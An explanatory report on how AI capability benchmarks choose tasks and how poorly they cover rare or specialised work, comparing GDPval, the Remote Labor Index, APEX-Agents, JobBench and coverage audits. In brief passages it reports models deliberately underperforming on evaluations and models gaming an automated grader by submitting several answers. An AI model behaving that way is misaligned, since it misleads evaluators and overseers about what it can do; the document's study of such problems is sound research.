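# How well AI capability evaluations cover rare, specialised tasks

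## What would it mean for a test to represent real tasks?

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software or, when given tools, carry out jobs on a computer. Developers evaluate their models before release, companies use the scores to choose between products, and governments look for early signs of danger, such as an ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks. Other tests examine how a system tends to behave. The difference matters because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, showing that a system can complete a task reveals little about when it will attempt it.

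Evaluators usually measure a model's abilities with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. The benchmark's makers choose an ability to measure, gather or write tasks that require it (the "items"), and decide what counts as success, such as matching a reference answer, writing a program that passes its tests, or being preferred by an expert. The model then attempts every item, sometimes several times. The score is usually the share of items it gets right, so a model that solves 150 of 200 items scores 75%.

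Those 200 items matter mainly as evidence about tasks outside the test. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and treated the items in each as a sample from a much larger set that its makers could have used. A score can therefore be read in two ways, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) names separately in its *New Report* of February 2026. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the questions in the test, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider error margins because it has to allow for the luck of which questions were chosen, so two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

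### What a sample can stand for

People who read a score usually have a broader set of tasks in mind than "similar questions", such as accountancy, office work or everything an attacker might ask for. The target distribution is the full range of tasks that a score should represent, with a weight on each. The weights may be hours worked, wages paid or damage done, and the choice changes the result. An hour of a surgeon's time counts the same as an hour of a cashier's if tasks are weighted by hours, but several times as much if they are weighted by wages.

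Test-makers can rarely draw from the target distribution, because nobody has a complete list of the tasks in it. They draw instead from a sampling frame, the list they do have, and the test cannot include tasks missing from that list. Sometimes they narrow the frame on purpose. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work on computers, left out sectors whose core work is not meaningfully digital. Often the frame is just whatever data was easy to get. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks took all their items from readily accessible datasets and a further 27.0% took some of them that way, while only 17.1% defined a space of tasks and drew at random from it. They give the example of AIME, a US school mathematics competition taken without calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model handles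 sums with awkward numbers. Adding more AIME questions would not fix this, and the error margins would not reflect it, because they account only for chance in drawing from the frame.

Coverage is the share of categories in a list of tasks that a test set includes at least once. Representativeness is how closely the make-up of the test set matches the target distribution. A test with 999 programming problems and one question on contract law covers both fields, but its mix of tasks matches almost nobody's work. Coverage also depends on how finely the list is divided. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) pooled 43 benchmarks and found that together they covered 56.5% of a list organised by field of work and 85.4% of another organised by activity. The 56.5% represents 13 of 23 broad job families, and a single task is enough for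 a family to count as covered. Coverage of the thousands of specific tasks within those families could be much lower.

A benchmark can return the same score every time and still systematically under-cover its subject, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) observes. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) borrows the principle from educational testing that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. The claim that a model can do bookkeeping needs different evidence from the claim that it passed 80% of a set of bookkeeping exercises, yet benchmarks that sample a small part of an occupation are sometimes named after the whole profession.

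### O\*NET, a list of work

Researchers who want a sampling frame for work, or a way to measure coverage, often use O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations and the tasks and activities each involves. O\*NET has 18,796 task statements, such as "prepare adjusting journal entries". Its classification has 1,016 occupational titles, 923 of them with detailed data. Much of this data comes from people who do the jobs or from experts on them. Respondents to O\*NET's questionnaire report whether each task is relevant to the occupation and, if so, how often people in it perform the task, on a seven-step scale from once a year or less to hourly or more.

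The list also misses some rare work. According to O\*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*, since release 29.0 a task has needed a relevance rating of at least 25% to stay on an occupation's list, up from 10%. A task that one in six practitioners considers part of the job would have stayed on the list under the old rule but is now dropped. Whole occupations can be missed too, because the contact person at a large employer may not know that someone in a rare occupation works there, according to O\*NET's *Supporting Statement Part B* (2018). And O\*NET describes paid occupations in one country, so it largely leaves out housework, most of the world's languages and the plans of criminals.

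### Three senses of "rare"

A task can be rare because people seldom do it or because it is specialised, meaning that few people are able to do it. Few firms write a product recall notice even once a year, but any competent writer could produce one, and many past notices are public. Reading a chest scan takes years of training, but radiologists do it all day and have published a vast literature about it.

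In the remaining sense, a task is rare when it seldom appears in a model's training data. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, explain why this should matter. Training adjusts a model slightly with each piece of text, and the expected adjustment in favour of any given fact is proportional to how often that fact appears. Training therefore reinforces common facts steadily, but later training on more common material often overwrites what little the model has learned about rare ones.

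Everyday conversation in Fongbe, a language of Benin, shows how much the three senses can differ. People there speak it constantly, and children can too, but the language has little presence on the web. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) compares it with Hausa, which has BBC and Voice of America services, and gives training data as the most plausible explanation for the models' weaker results in Fongbe. This is a conjecture, because neither OpenAI nor Google discloses which languages are in its training data, but it fits a wider pattern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia.

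| Task | Seldom done | Doable by few people | Scarce in training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a product recall notice | Yes | No | No |
| Reading a chest scan | No | Yes | No |
| Everyday conversation in Fongbe | Not in Benin | Not in Benin | Yes |
| Diagnosing one particular rare disease | Yes | Yes | Usually |

The entries for Fongbe also show that whether a task seldom occurs depends on the target distribution. Conversations in Fongbe are rare in American offices but common in Abomey.

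Each sense causes a different difficulty for evaluators. Tasks that are seldom done hardly appear in a sample drawn in proportion to how often tasks are done. Tasks that few people can do are expensive to write and grade, however common they are, because the same few people must do both. Only scarcity in training data is a direct reason to expect the model to fail. The argument that a model probably cannot do a task because it is rare expert work therefore holds only if the work is also thinly documented.

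### Three questions a test may answer

Suppose task type *i* makes up a share *wᵢ* of all work and a model succeeds at it with probability *sᵢ*. A test could measure the weighted average, the sum of *wᵢ* × *sᵢ* over all types, which is the model's success rate on a randomly chosen piece of work. It could instead measure breadth, the share of task types on which *sᵢ* reaches a required standard, with every type counted equally. Or it could measure whether *sᵢ* for a single named task is high enough to be useful.

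An invented economy with 1,000 task types shows how far the answers can diverge. Fifty types make up 90% of all work. The other 950 are equally common and share the remaining 10%, so each accounts for about one piece of work in 9,500. They form a long tail: many task types that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of the total. Now take a model that always succeeds at the 50 common types and at 100 of the rare ones, and always fails at the rest. Its weighted average is

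0.90 + 0.10 × (100 ÷ 950) ≈ 0.91,

or about 91%. It masters 150 types out of 1,000, which is 15%. Both figures are correct, and from neither can anyone work out whether the model can do rare task number 612. A person who knew the whole set-up could put the odds for a rare task picked blindly at a little over 10%, but for number 612 itself the answer is simply yes or no. The average is also remarkably insensitive to the tail. Take away all 100 rare abilities and it slips from 91% to 90%.

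Economic questions mostly call for the weighted average or for breadth. The average is more useful to an employer estimating how many hours a model could save, because failures on rare tasks affect few hours. Benchmarks of paid work, such as OpenAI's GDPval, are designed to measure something like this average. Breadth matters for whether a job can be done without a person. If software handles all of a bookkeeper's work except the unusual cases, the bookkeeper is still needed for those.

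Security questions are mostly about a specific task. Difficult steps in making a pathogen make up almost none of the work people do, but an attacker may need help with one of them only once. Dangerous-capability evaluations, which look for abilities that could cause severe harm, therefore cannot rely on an average over ordinary tasks. Commercial questions can also be about a specific task, such as an airline's emergency procedure, and some security questions are about averages. A bank that faces thousands of routine fraud attempts a day cares about how well fraudsters do on average.

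A genuine success shows that a model can do a named task, but a failure may show only that the evaluators used the wrong prompt, gave the model poor tools or stopped too early. The prompting, tools and effort used to bring out what a model can do are called elicitation. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that elicitation made more difference than the choice of model version on certain multi-step tasks. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore treats a developer's result as a lower bound on what the model can do, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a given dangerous task.

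### Two errors about the tail

Overestimating ability in the tail means crediting a model with rare abilities it lacks. In the invented economy, a reader who takes 91% as the model's chance of being able to do any given task overestimates that chance for rare tasks by a factor of more than eight. Real models show similar gaps. Badhe and colleagues describe models that do well on standardised bar exam questions but invent answers about local statutes and the procedural rules of lower courts. They also report a study in which open-source models missed about 60% of the rare diseases in a set of patient records, even when the prompt included the relevant signs and symptoms.

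A score can overstate a model's ability even on the tasks tested, because the model may have seen the questions in training or the scoring may check too little. Hua and colleagues examined a task from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, that requires a script to upload a given file of user records. They wrote one script that uploaded five dummy users, another that uploaded only the first row and a third that scrambled every email address. All three passed all six tests. Weak checking is probably a greater hazard in specialised work, where fewer people would notice that a plausible result is wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest AI agents (systems that act through tools over many steps) can do and the real tasks they perform reliably.

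A test underestimates ability in the tail when it misses rare abilities that a model has. If a test draws 100 items from the invented economy in proportion to frequency, about ten will come from the tail, and the model will pass one of them, perhaps two. A reader might fairly conclude that the model is weak at rare tasks in general, but would miss almost all of the 100 rare tasks it can do, any of which could matter to a security service. Poor elicitation also hides abilities, even when the test includes the right task. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* cites evidence that models can hide abilities too, by deliberately underperforming on evaluations.

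One test of one model can produce both errors, and correcting the first may not correct the second. An evaluator who lowers every score to allow for leaked questions and lenient grading gets a lower average but learns nothing about the tasks the test left out. Treating every gap as a sign of danger would be equally mistaken. Limited testing creates uncertainty, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses, but does not prove that a hidden capability exists.

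## How do benchmarks of economic work choose their tasks?

Benchmark developers can write up and grade only a tiny fraction of paid work, so they narrow the field in steps. Rare work can drop out at several of these steps, often for reasons unrelated to whether a model could do it. The main benchmarks start from different sources, including wage statistics, finished freelance jobs and surveys of workers, so they leave out different kinds of work.

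### From the national accounts down

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) works from the top down, starting with the sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Nine sectors qualified, from real estate at 13.8% to information at 5.4%, and together they make up about three-quarters of the economy. This first step excluded work that belongs mainly to smaller sectors, including farming, mining, construction, transport and teaching.

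They then listed 831 occupations and assigned each to the sector that employs most of its members. They removed 70 "All Other" categories from the list, which group jobs that fit no specific heading. One of these, "Computer Occupations, All Other", includes penetration testers, whom organisations pay to break into their systems and find weaknesses. Penetration testers were therefore left out because of how the government classifies their occupation, even though their work is clearly relevant to anyone worried about cyberattacks.

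The next filter was for digital work. A language model, GPT-4o, labelled each of an occupation's O\*NET tasks as digital or not, and the occupation stayed in if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total. Patwardhan and colleagues weighted each task by the average of three survey ratings (frequency, importance and relevance), after dividing each rating by its maximum. This gives infrequent tasks much more weight than the time they take. A task that people do hourly, with an importance of 4 out of 5 and a relevance of 90%, gets

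(7/7 + 4/5 + 90/100) ÷ 3 = 0.90.

A task that people do once a year or less, but that has the highest importance and is relevant to half of them, gets

(1/7 + 5/5 + 50/100) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.55.

GDPval gives the yearly task about three-fifths the weight of the hourly one, although people do it perhaps a thousandth as often. However, it used these weights only to decide which occupations qualified, not to choose the test tasks. The 60% rule also applies to whole occupations, so an occupation with 55% digital tasks is excluded entirely, including its digital tasks. Registered nurses qualify, but GDPval tests only the nursing work done at a computer.

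Patwardhan and colleagues made the last cut by total pay, which is the number of people in an occupation multiplied by their average earnings. In each sector they kept the five digital occupations with the highest totals. Retail supplied only four, which left 44 occupations earning about $3 trillion a year. Because total pay depends on headcount, this method excludes small occupations almost automatically. In professional, scientific and technical services, project management specialists came fifth with $108.8 billion. A specialism of 5,000 people would have needed average pay of about $21.8 million to displace them. Even in real estate, where the fifth-place total was lowest (concierges, with $1.8 billion), 5,000 people would have had to earn more than $360,000 each. The list does include specialised occupations that employ enough people, such as lawyers, pharmacists and mechanical engineers.

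Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then drew on their own work to write 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a professional's finished work for comparison. At least three reviewers checked every task. One, from the same occupation, assessed how representative it was and whether a colleague could complete it with the material supplied. These checks suit a test of ordinary work, but they count against assignments that come up once in a career or that only a handful of colleagues could manage. Experts rated the finished tasks 4.43 out of 5 on average for representativeness.

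GDPval has 30 tasks for each occupation, whatever its size. Registered nurses earn about 180 times as much in total as concierges, but the two occupations have the same number of tasks, so a GDPval score is not the pay-weighted average that the selection procedure might suggest. The public part of the benchmark has five tasks per occupation, 220 in all. It involves 208 of the 1,470 O\*NET tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted, or 14%.

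They also say that this first version excludes manual work and tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge (know-how that people cannot easily write down), personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. These exclusions probably affect specialised work more than office work in general. For example, an engineer who maintains one manufacturer's control system may depend on its proprietary software, habits learned from older colleagues and telephone calls to the plant.

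### The case for starting with the largest occupations

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) explains that the designers chose the largest occupations because AI could do most for productivity there. Patwardhan and colleagues add that figures on AI adoption arrive late, since earlier technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread. Testing what models can do in these occupations gives earlier notice of effects on a great deal of pay.

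The time experts spend grading is another argument for covering fewer occupations. For their main results, Patwardhan and colleagues had each model attempt the 220 public tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt. Each of the resulting 1,980 comparisons per model took more than an hour on average, so grading one model took about a year of an expert's working time. With five tasks for each of the 761 occupations left after the first clean-up, the same procedure would take about 17 years per model.

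Choosing occupations by total pay, as GDPval does, works well for measuring the average effect of AI, but less well for measuring breadth or ability at a single task. OpenAI describes GDPval as an early step and plans to add occupations, but if it keeps choosing them this way, the smallest occupations will come last.

### Finished freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index*, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety developed with the data company Scale AI, draws its tasks from work that people have already completed. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They found O\*NET less suited to this market because it describes long-term occupations. They removed categories that require physical labour, such as local photography, and those whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's rank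 in search engines. They also removed work that graders could not easily inspect in a web browser, such as code that runs on servers. This left 43 categories.

Mazeika and colleagues advertised in each category and recruited 358 freelancers, who sold them 550 past projects for an average of $41 each. Reviewers then discarded projects that were incomplete, depended on talking to a client or used file formats that the grading software could not display. The final set has 240 projects in 23 of the 43 eligible categories. Mazeika and colleagues say that their filtering shifted the mix only slightly. They show that completion times match those of a random sample of Upwork jobs, but this is poor evidence that the kinds of work match, and losing almost half the eligible categories is a large loss of coverage.

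Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* includes only tasks whose output people can judge by eye or ear. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, consider this the most notable criterion. It explains why the index leans towards design, video, audio and 3D models. According to the RLI paper, the index also leaves out customer service and tutoring because they need direct contact with clients. The tasks were bought from freelancers, who could sell only work that they were free to share, which probably excludes most confidential legal, financial and security work.

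Unusually, the index has a step aimed at uncommon kinds of work. Mazeika and colleagues commissioned or bought seven projects of kinds missing from Upwork's list. They also searched the web for good examples of other digital work and got permission to use 33. Up to a sixth of the index therefore comes from outside the main sampling frame. These projects add variety but are not a random sample of uncommon work, because people put their most presentable projects online and researchers have to recognise an unfamiliar kind of work before they can ask to use it.

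### Tasks selected by how models perform

Mercor, a company that recruits experts to write tasks and sells such tasks as training data, built APEX-Agents around three jobs: investment banking analyst, management consultant and corporate lawyer. The original version had 480 tasks, 160 for each profession, set in 33 simulated projects with an average of more than 160 files each. According to Epoch AI's *APEX-Agents*, the task writers had five to ten years of experience at top-tier firms. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* names Goldman Sachs, McKinsey and the law firm Cravath among these employers. The tasks are specialised but cover a very narrow range of work, which excludes, for example, that of a lawyer who handles farm tenancies.

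Mercor's experts also used language models to make the tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham could not tell how far this made the tasks unrepresentative of actual work. Rewriting tasks until current models struggle probably makes those models score lower than they would on a typical day's work in the same profession. This bias fades as new models arrive, because tasks that a model failed in 2025 may be routine for one in 2026.

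Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) based *JobBench* on work that people would like to hand over to AI. They used a survey in which more than 1,500 US workers rated their O\*NET duties from 1 to 5 by how much they wanted AI to take them over. They kept occupations with an average rating above 3, ranked these by total wages and chose 35. Within each occupation, they kept the duties that scored above 3 and could be turned into digital, gradable tasks. The resulting tasks differ from GDPval's even for the same job. Reporters, for example, most wanted help with checking facts against source material. In JobBench, the model has to compare several years of water-quality data before proposing a story, whereas in GDPval it has to produce an edited article from a ready-made packet of sources.

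This choice favours tedious work and leaves out duties that people enjoy or regard as the core of their expertise, which probably include some rare skills. It lets in a few smaller occupations, such as petroleum engineers and biostatisticians, although wages still influenced the ranking. JobBench has only 130 tasks, 65 in its main set and 65 in an easier one, so the main set has about two per occupation. In the results on the JobBench website, GPT-5.2 scores 88 for human resources specialists and 0 for petroleum engineers. Each score is based on so few tasks that the 0 is very weak evidence of how well the model handles petroleum engineering.

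Li and colleagues applied one more filter, which works in the opposite direction to Mercor's. They ran several AI agents on each draft task and kept it only if the agents' combined attempts met more than 90% of its grading requirements. This removes impossible tasks and tasks with faulty grading, but also sound tasks that were beyond every model tested. JobBench therefore contains almost nothing that would reveal a later model's ability to do something none of those agents could.

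### What people already ask AI to do

A developer can also sample from the requests that people send to its models. The sampling frame is then a usage log, and the weights reflect demand for AI instead of wages. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, matches conversations to O\*NET tasks. HealthBench Professional, an OpenAI benchmark, turns logged conversations into test items. According to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, it consists of 525 real conversations between clinicians and a version of ChatGPT. These are not a random sample of the log, because clinicians were deliberately trying to make the model fail in about a third of them, and OpenAI favoured examples on which its own models did poorly.

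A log of AI use can contain requests that no one would predict from an official list of occupations. But it records the work that people bring to AI, which may differ greatly from the work they do. People stop asking for help with tasks that a model handles badly, and if a firm forbids AI for confidential work, that work won't appear in the log. Patwardhan and colleagues count usage patterns as a lagging indicator of AI's effects, and they wanted GDPval to cover areas where few people use AI yet.

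Privacy rules exclude more of the rare tasks. If only one or two people have made a certain kind of request, a published count could expose them. Publishers therefore leave out tasks that fall below a minimum number of conversations, and sometimes of separate accounts. Suppose the minimum is 15 conversations. A task that makes up one in 100,000 conversations would appear about ten times in a sample of one million and would usually go unreported. In a sample of ten million, it would appear about 100 times, well above the minimum.

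A larger sample does not help if a task is left out because too few accounts are involved. Three specialists who use a model every day for work that nobody else does may produce thousands of conversations, but they will never meet a minimum of five accounts. The developer can still find their requests in its own records, but outside researchers who rely on the published tables may wrongly conclude that nobody uses AI for that work.

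### Scores in late 2026

In February 2026, Brand and Burnham recorded top scores of 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. All three scores have risen sharply since. The table shows the latest results, along with the average times humans took where the benchmarks' makers or reviewers report them.

| Benchmark | Size | Source of tasks | Average human time | Grading | Latest top score |
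|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public | Experts in 44 large occupations | 7 hours | Experts compare the output with a professional's | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, April 2026); 88.3% in Mercor's version (Opus 5.5, autumn 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 projects | Mostly past work bought from freelancers | 29 hours | People decide whether a client would accept the output | 15.8% (Fable 5, July 2026) |
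| APEX-Agents 1.1 | 240 tasks | Experts from leading firms in three professions | 2 hours (original version) | AI judge with an expert's checklist | 84.2% (Gemini 4 Carbon, autumn 2026) |
| JobBench | 130 tasks, 65 in the main set | Duties that workers want to delegate | – | AI judge with linked criteria | 45.9% (Opus 4.7, May 2026) |
| HealthBench Professional | 525 conversations | Clinicians' use of ChatGPT | – | AI judge with physicians' criteria | 64.5% (GPT-6 Astra, autumn 2026) |

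GPT-5.5's scores vary widely with the choice of test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that the model's work equalled or beat a professional's on 84.9% of GDPval tasks. The same model scored 42.7% on JobBench and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Differences in the kinds of work explain only part of this spread, because the grading standards differ too. JobBench gives credit for a line of reasoning only if every step is correct, and the Remote Labor Index counts a project only if a reasonable client would accept all of it. Quoting just one of these figures as the model's ability to do "economic work" would be misleading.

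The GDPval figures in the table come from two different procedures. OpenAI counts wins and ties as judged by human experts, while Mercor uses an AI judge on 213 of the public tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its September 2026 model, lists no GDPval result. In Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, five leading models score 10 to 18 points lower on 132 new GDPval-style tasks than on the public ones. Opus 5.5, for example, falls from 88.3% to 75.8%. Mercor reports that an earlier group of models lost 13 to 27 points. Models may have trained on the public tasks or on close imitations of them, or the new tasks may be harder. Mercor sells new tasks, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they matter.

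Scores from AI judges can also be too high. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes an automated judge that was tuned to agree with human graders on older models. It scored newer models far too high, giving 17.9% to GPT-5.5, where people gave 6.25%, and 18.8% to Opus 4.8, where people gave 8.33%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude, which a grader would notice only by opening the 3D file. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so automated grading may be good enough for comparing models even where it overstates what they can do.

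The best score on the Remote Labor Index, which is graded by people, rose from 2.5% at launch in October 2025 to 15.8% in an update that Clark (2026) dates to July 2026 in *Import AI 464*. Better testing explains some of the rise. Brand and Burnham note that the first evaluations gave models one hour and little relevant software. By July, testers allowed up to 24 hours, supplied more than 30 professional applications and added a second AI agent to criticise the work before submission. But Opus 4.5 had scored only about 4% even with a longer time limit and more software than in the first evaluations, so much of the later gain probably reflects better models.

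The human times in the table are a poor guide to how hard projects are for AI. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the index did not fall as projects took people longer, and if anything rose slightly. Models could finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

### Tasks that arrive ready to do

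Brand and Burnham's main criticism of GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents is that their tasks are too self-contained. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply exactly the information each task needs. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant files and half-finished projects, but like the others it gives the model a single set of instructions and grades a single result. None of the tasks involve clarifying a request with a client, learning from feedback or fitting the work to a company's wider plans. The test-makers have also removed confidential and personal details, which may simplify the material. Brand and Burnham expect progress on these benchmarks to track how useful AI really is, but mainly as an assistant for separate pieces of work. They think even near-perfect scores would mean that professionals spend more time delegating and checking, as programmers already do, and would not show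 that AI can take over whole jobs.

Several experiments support the criticism. Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out hints such as where to find a figure in the files, and GPT-5 did worse. Models scored 26 to 31 points higher on JobBench's easier set, which covers the same occupations but has fewer conflicts between sources and needs no web search. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, found that two models, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, searched the simulated emails and messages for clarifying information on only about 15% of attempts, although their instructions said it might be there. When Kimi K3 did search them, its success rate was about 30 points higher.

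The problem is likely to be worse for specialised work, where much of the skill lies in noticing that a case is unusual. Suppose a tax question depends on an obscure treaty. If the test-maker puts the treaty in the folder, the model gets a clue that an ordinary accountant would have missed. Readers could then take a high score as evidence of expert judgement, when the model has shown only that it can apply a document. Self-contained tests can also understate what a model can do. Brand and Burnham suspect that awkward tools lowered models' scores on APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, and a model might work better with a specialist's own software.

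Making tasks less tidy makes them harder to grade. In July 2026 Mercor found that models were raising their APEX-Agents scores by giving several answers to a question, because the checklist gave credit to any response that included the right one. Bennett and colleagues responded with a stricter judge and a smaller set of 80 tasks per profession, which experts audited three times to ensure that each had one correct answer in the files. The better-specified tasks raised scores overall, so the 84.2% in the table is not comparable with February's 30%. The audits made the grading fairer but ruled out questions that competent specialists would disagree on.

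## How much of the world of work do existing benchmarks cover?

Each benchmark leaves out different work, so one might cover work that another misses. Wang and colleagues tested this in March 2026 by pooling 43 AI agent benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in total, and comparing them with the US labour market.

Wang and colleagues included a benchmark if the AI works through its tasks step by step in an interactive setting, such as a web browser, and at least some of the tasks correspond to real work. The pool contains GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, but also tests of online shopping, bug fixing and household robots. They left out benchmarks that ask single questions, and they acknowledge that some fields that look neglected in their results have plenty of these simpler tests.

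### Matching test tasks to jobs

The audit compares the pool with two lists derived from O\*NET. The first divides work by field into 23 job families, then occupations, then tasks; 743 of the occupations and 5,806 of the tasks involve computer use. The second divides work by activity, and its finest level has 41 entries, such as "getting information", which Wang and colleagues call skills.

The language model GPT-5 matched each benchmark task to every branch on a list that applied to it. Coverage is the share of branches with at least one matching task.

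To save money, Wang and colleagues mapped only a sample of tasks from each large benchmark. They drew five at a time and stopped when new batches added almost nothing to coverage, which left 10,288 tasks. This rule works for common kinds of task but tends to end the sampling before rare ones turn up. For WorkArena, a test of routine office work, they mapped 300 of 16,833 tasks. They replayed the sampling 500 times in shuffled order and got stable results, but they shuffled only the tasks they had already drawn, so this check could not reveal unusual kinds of work among WorkArena's other 16,533 tasks.

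People checked the mapping on 90 examples and agreed with the model on about 91% of fields and 89% of activities. In a larger check, described in an appendix, three graduate students graded 20 examples from each benchmark and agreed with the model 92% and 93% of the time. Many disagreements came from vague task descriptions. For instance, building a music recommendation system could belong to media or computing.

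These error rates are low enough for comparing large fields but not small ones. If the model mislabelled 9% of the tasks, more than 900 would have wrong or missing labels. Legal work accounts for only about 58 matches in the whole audit, so wrongly added labels could inflate that number considerably, or missing ones could leave out much of the legal work that is there. A random check of 90 examples would more likely than not include no legal tasks.

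### Mostly programming

Computing and mathematics dominate the benchmarks, although Wang and colleagues put this job family at 7.6% of US employment. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, the education company DeepLearning.AI's summary of the audit, lists 8,622 examples in the family, about 45% of the audit's total of 19,179. That total is larger than the number of tasks mapped, presumably because a task that fits several families counts once in each.

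The imbalance may be greater than the audit suggests. According to the same summary, 5.2 million people work in computing and mathematics, which is closer to 3% than 7.6% of the roughly 155 million jobs in the United States. The 7.6% figure may be a share of digital work only.

Physical work explains some of the mismatch, since nobody expects a language model to lay bricks. But Wang and colleagues also found few examples in three fields where most of the work is digital:

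| Job family | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

DeepLearning.AI's summary gives 676 management examples, which would be 3.5% of the total, but even that is less than a tenth of its count for computing. The digital shares deserve more caution because another language model produced them by labelling each O\*NET task either "digital" or "physical", with no option for work that consists mainly of dealing with people. Settling a dispute between two employees, for example, fits neither label. Some of management's 88% is therefore probably work that an agent could not do through a computer alone.

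Benchmarks also cover work activities unevenly. Their tasks are concentrated in getting information and working with computers, which make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each occupation's workers are weighted by the activity's importance to their job. Few tasks test activities that involve other people, although most jobs include them. The benchmarks also contain few long tasks outside computing, business and office work, so other fields may be covered only by short, simple tasks.

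Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to convenience, because developers prefer tasks that are easy to specify and have results that are easy to verify. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the selection rules of the main economic benchmarks, several of which discard tasks that are hard to grade.

### An older imbalance

AI benchmarks were already a poor match for work before AI agents existed. *Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2021) compared 328 AI benchmarks with 59 generic work tasks taken from surveys of workers and from O\*NET. The work tasks included lifting people and reading letters, while the benchmarks included Atari games and image recognition. The two lists had so little in common that they were difficult to match directly, so the paper linked both to 14 cognitive abilities, such as planning, visual processing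 and communication.

This indirect route is useful for uncommon work because a task can have relevant benchmarks even if nobody has ever tested it directly. For example, a program must be able to plan to play Go well, and many jobs also need planning. However, this approach assumes that planning in Go and planning an audit draw on the same ability, which may be false for a machine.

Tolan and colleagues then measured how much attention each benchmark received by counting the documents that mentioned it in an archive of AI news and research. They found almost no activity between 2008 and 2018 on social interaction or on metacognition, which includes knowing the limits of one's own abilities. Visual processing received a lot of attention, although few occupations depended heavily on it. The imbalance grew over the decade.

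Their measure reflects researchers' interest, whereas Wang and colleagues counted test tasks, so the results do not form a single trend. Still, benchmark developers seem to have moved from images to software, both convenient subjects, while work with other people remained little tested.

### Does programming deserve its large share?

Programming could reasonably make up a larger share of benchmarks than of jobs, because people use software in every field and a model that writes it well can automate parts of an accountant's or an engineer's job. Wang and colleagues accept this, and DeepLearning.AI's summary describes software engineering as in some ways "an incubator" for using agents in other kinds of work.

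The argument works well for jobs in which the program is most of the solution, such as reconciling two ledgers, but less well when the hard part is knowing what the program should do. An engineer who designs a pressure vessel has to choose the right safety standard before calculating anything, and a bug-fixing test doesn't measure the ability to make that choice. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that general programming benchmarks miss much of what is particular to other fields.

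They recommend more tests in management and law, which are large, highly digital and well paid. This would make benchmarks more representative but barely improve their coverage of rare work. An occupation with 5,000 members accounts for about one in every 31,000 US jobs, so even a sample of 10,288 tasks that matched US employment perfectly would probably include nothing from it.

### What counts as covered

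The audit's overall figures of 56.5% for fields and 85.4% for activities are 13 ÷ 23 and 35 ÷ 41. Wang and colleagues do not state the level at which they counted, but every individual benchmark's score for fields is also a whole number of twenty-thirds: GDPval's 47.8% is 11 of 23, for example. This would be an extraordinary coincidence if they had counted occupations or tasks instead of job families. (Three of the scores for activities are multiples of one-ninth instead, which suggests that the audit used a coarser list for those benchmarks.)

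Because a family apparently needs only one match to count as covered, the 58 or so legal examples contribute as much to the 56.5% as the thousands in computing. Thirteen examples from 13 occupations could produce the same figure while covering less than 2% of the 743 occupations that involve computer use. The real share must be higher, since GDPval alone draws on 44 occupations, but the 56.5% does not measure coverage of rare occupations within a family.

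Individual scores are hard to interpret for the same reason. GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose AI assistants, covers 11 families, as many as GDPval, even though GDPval's tasks come from professionals in all those occupations. GAIA was also one of the two benchmarks on which people and the mapping model disagreed most. The Remote Labor Index covers only five families, but Wang and colleagues judged it on nine public tasks, compared with 240 projects in the full index.

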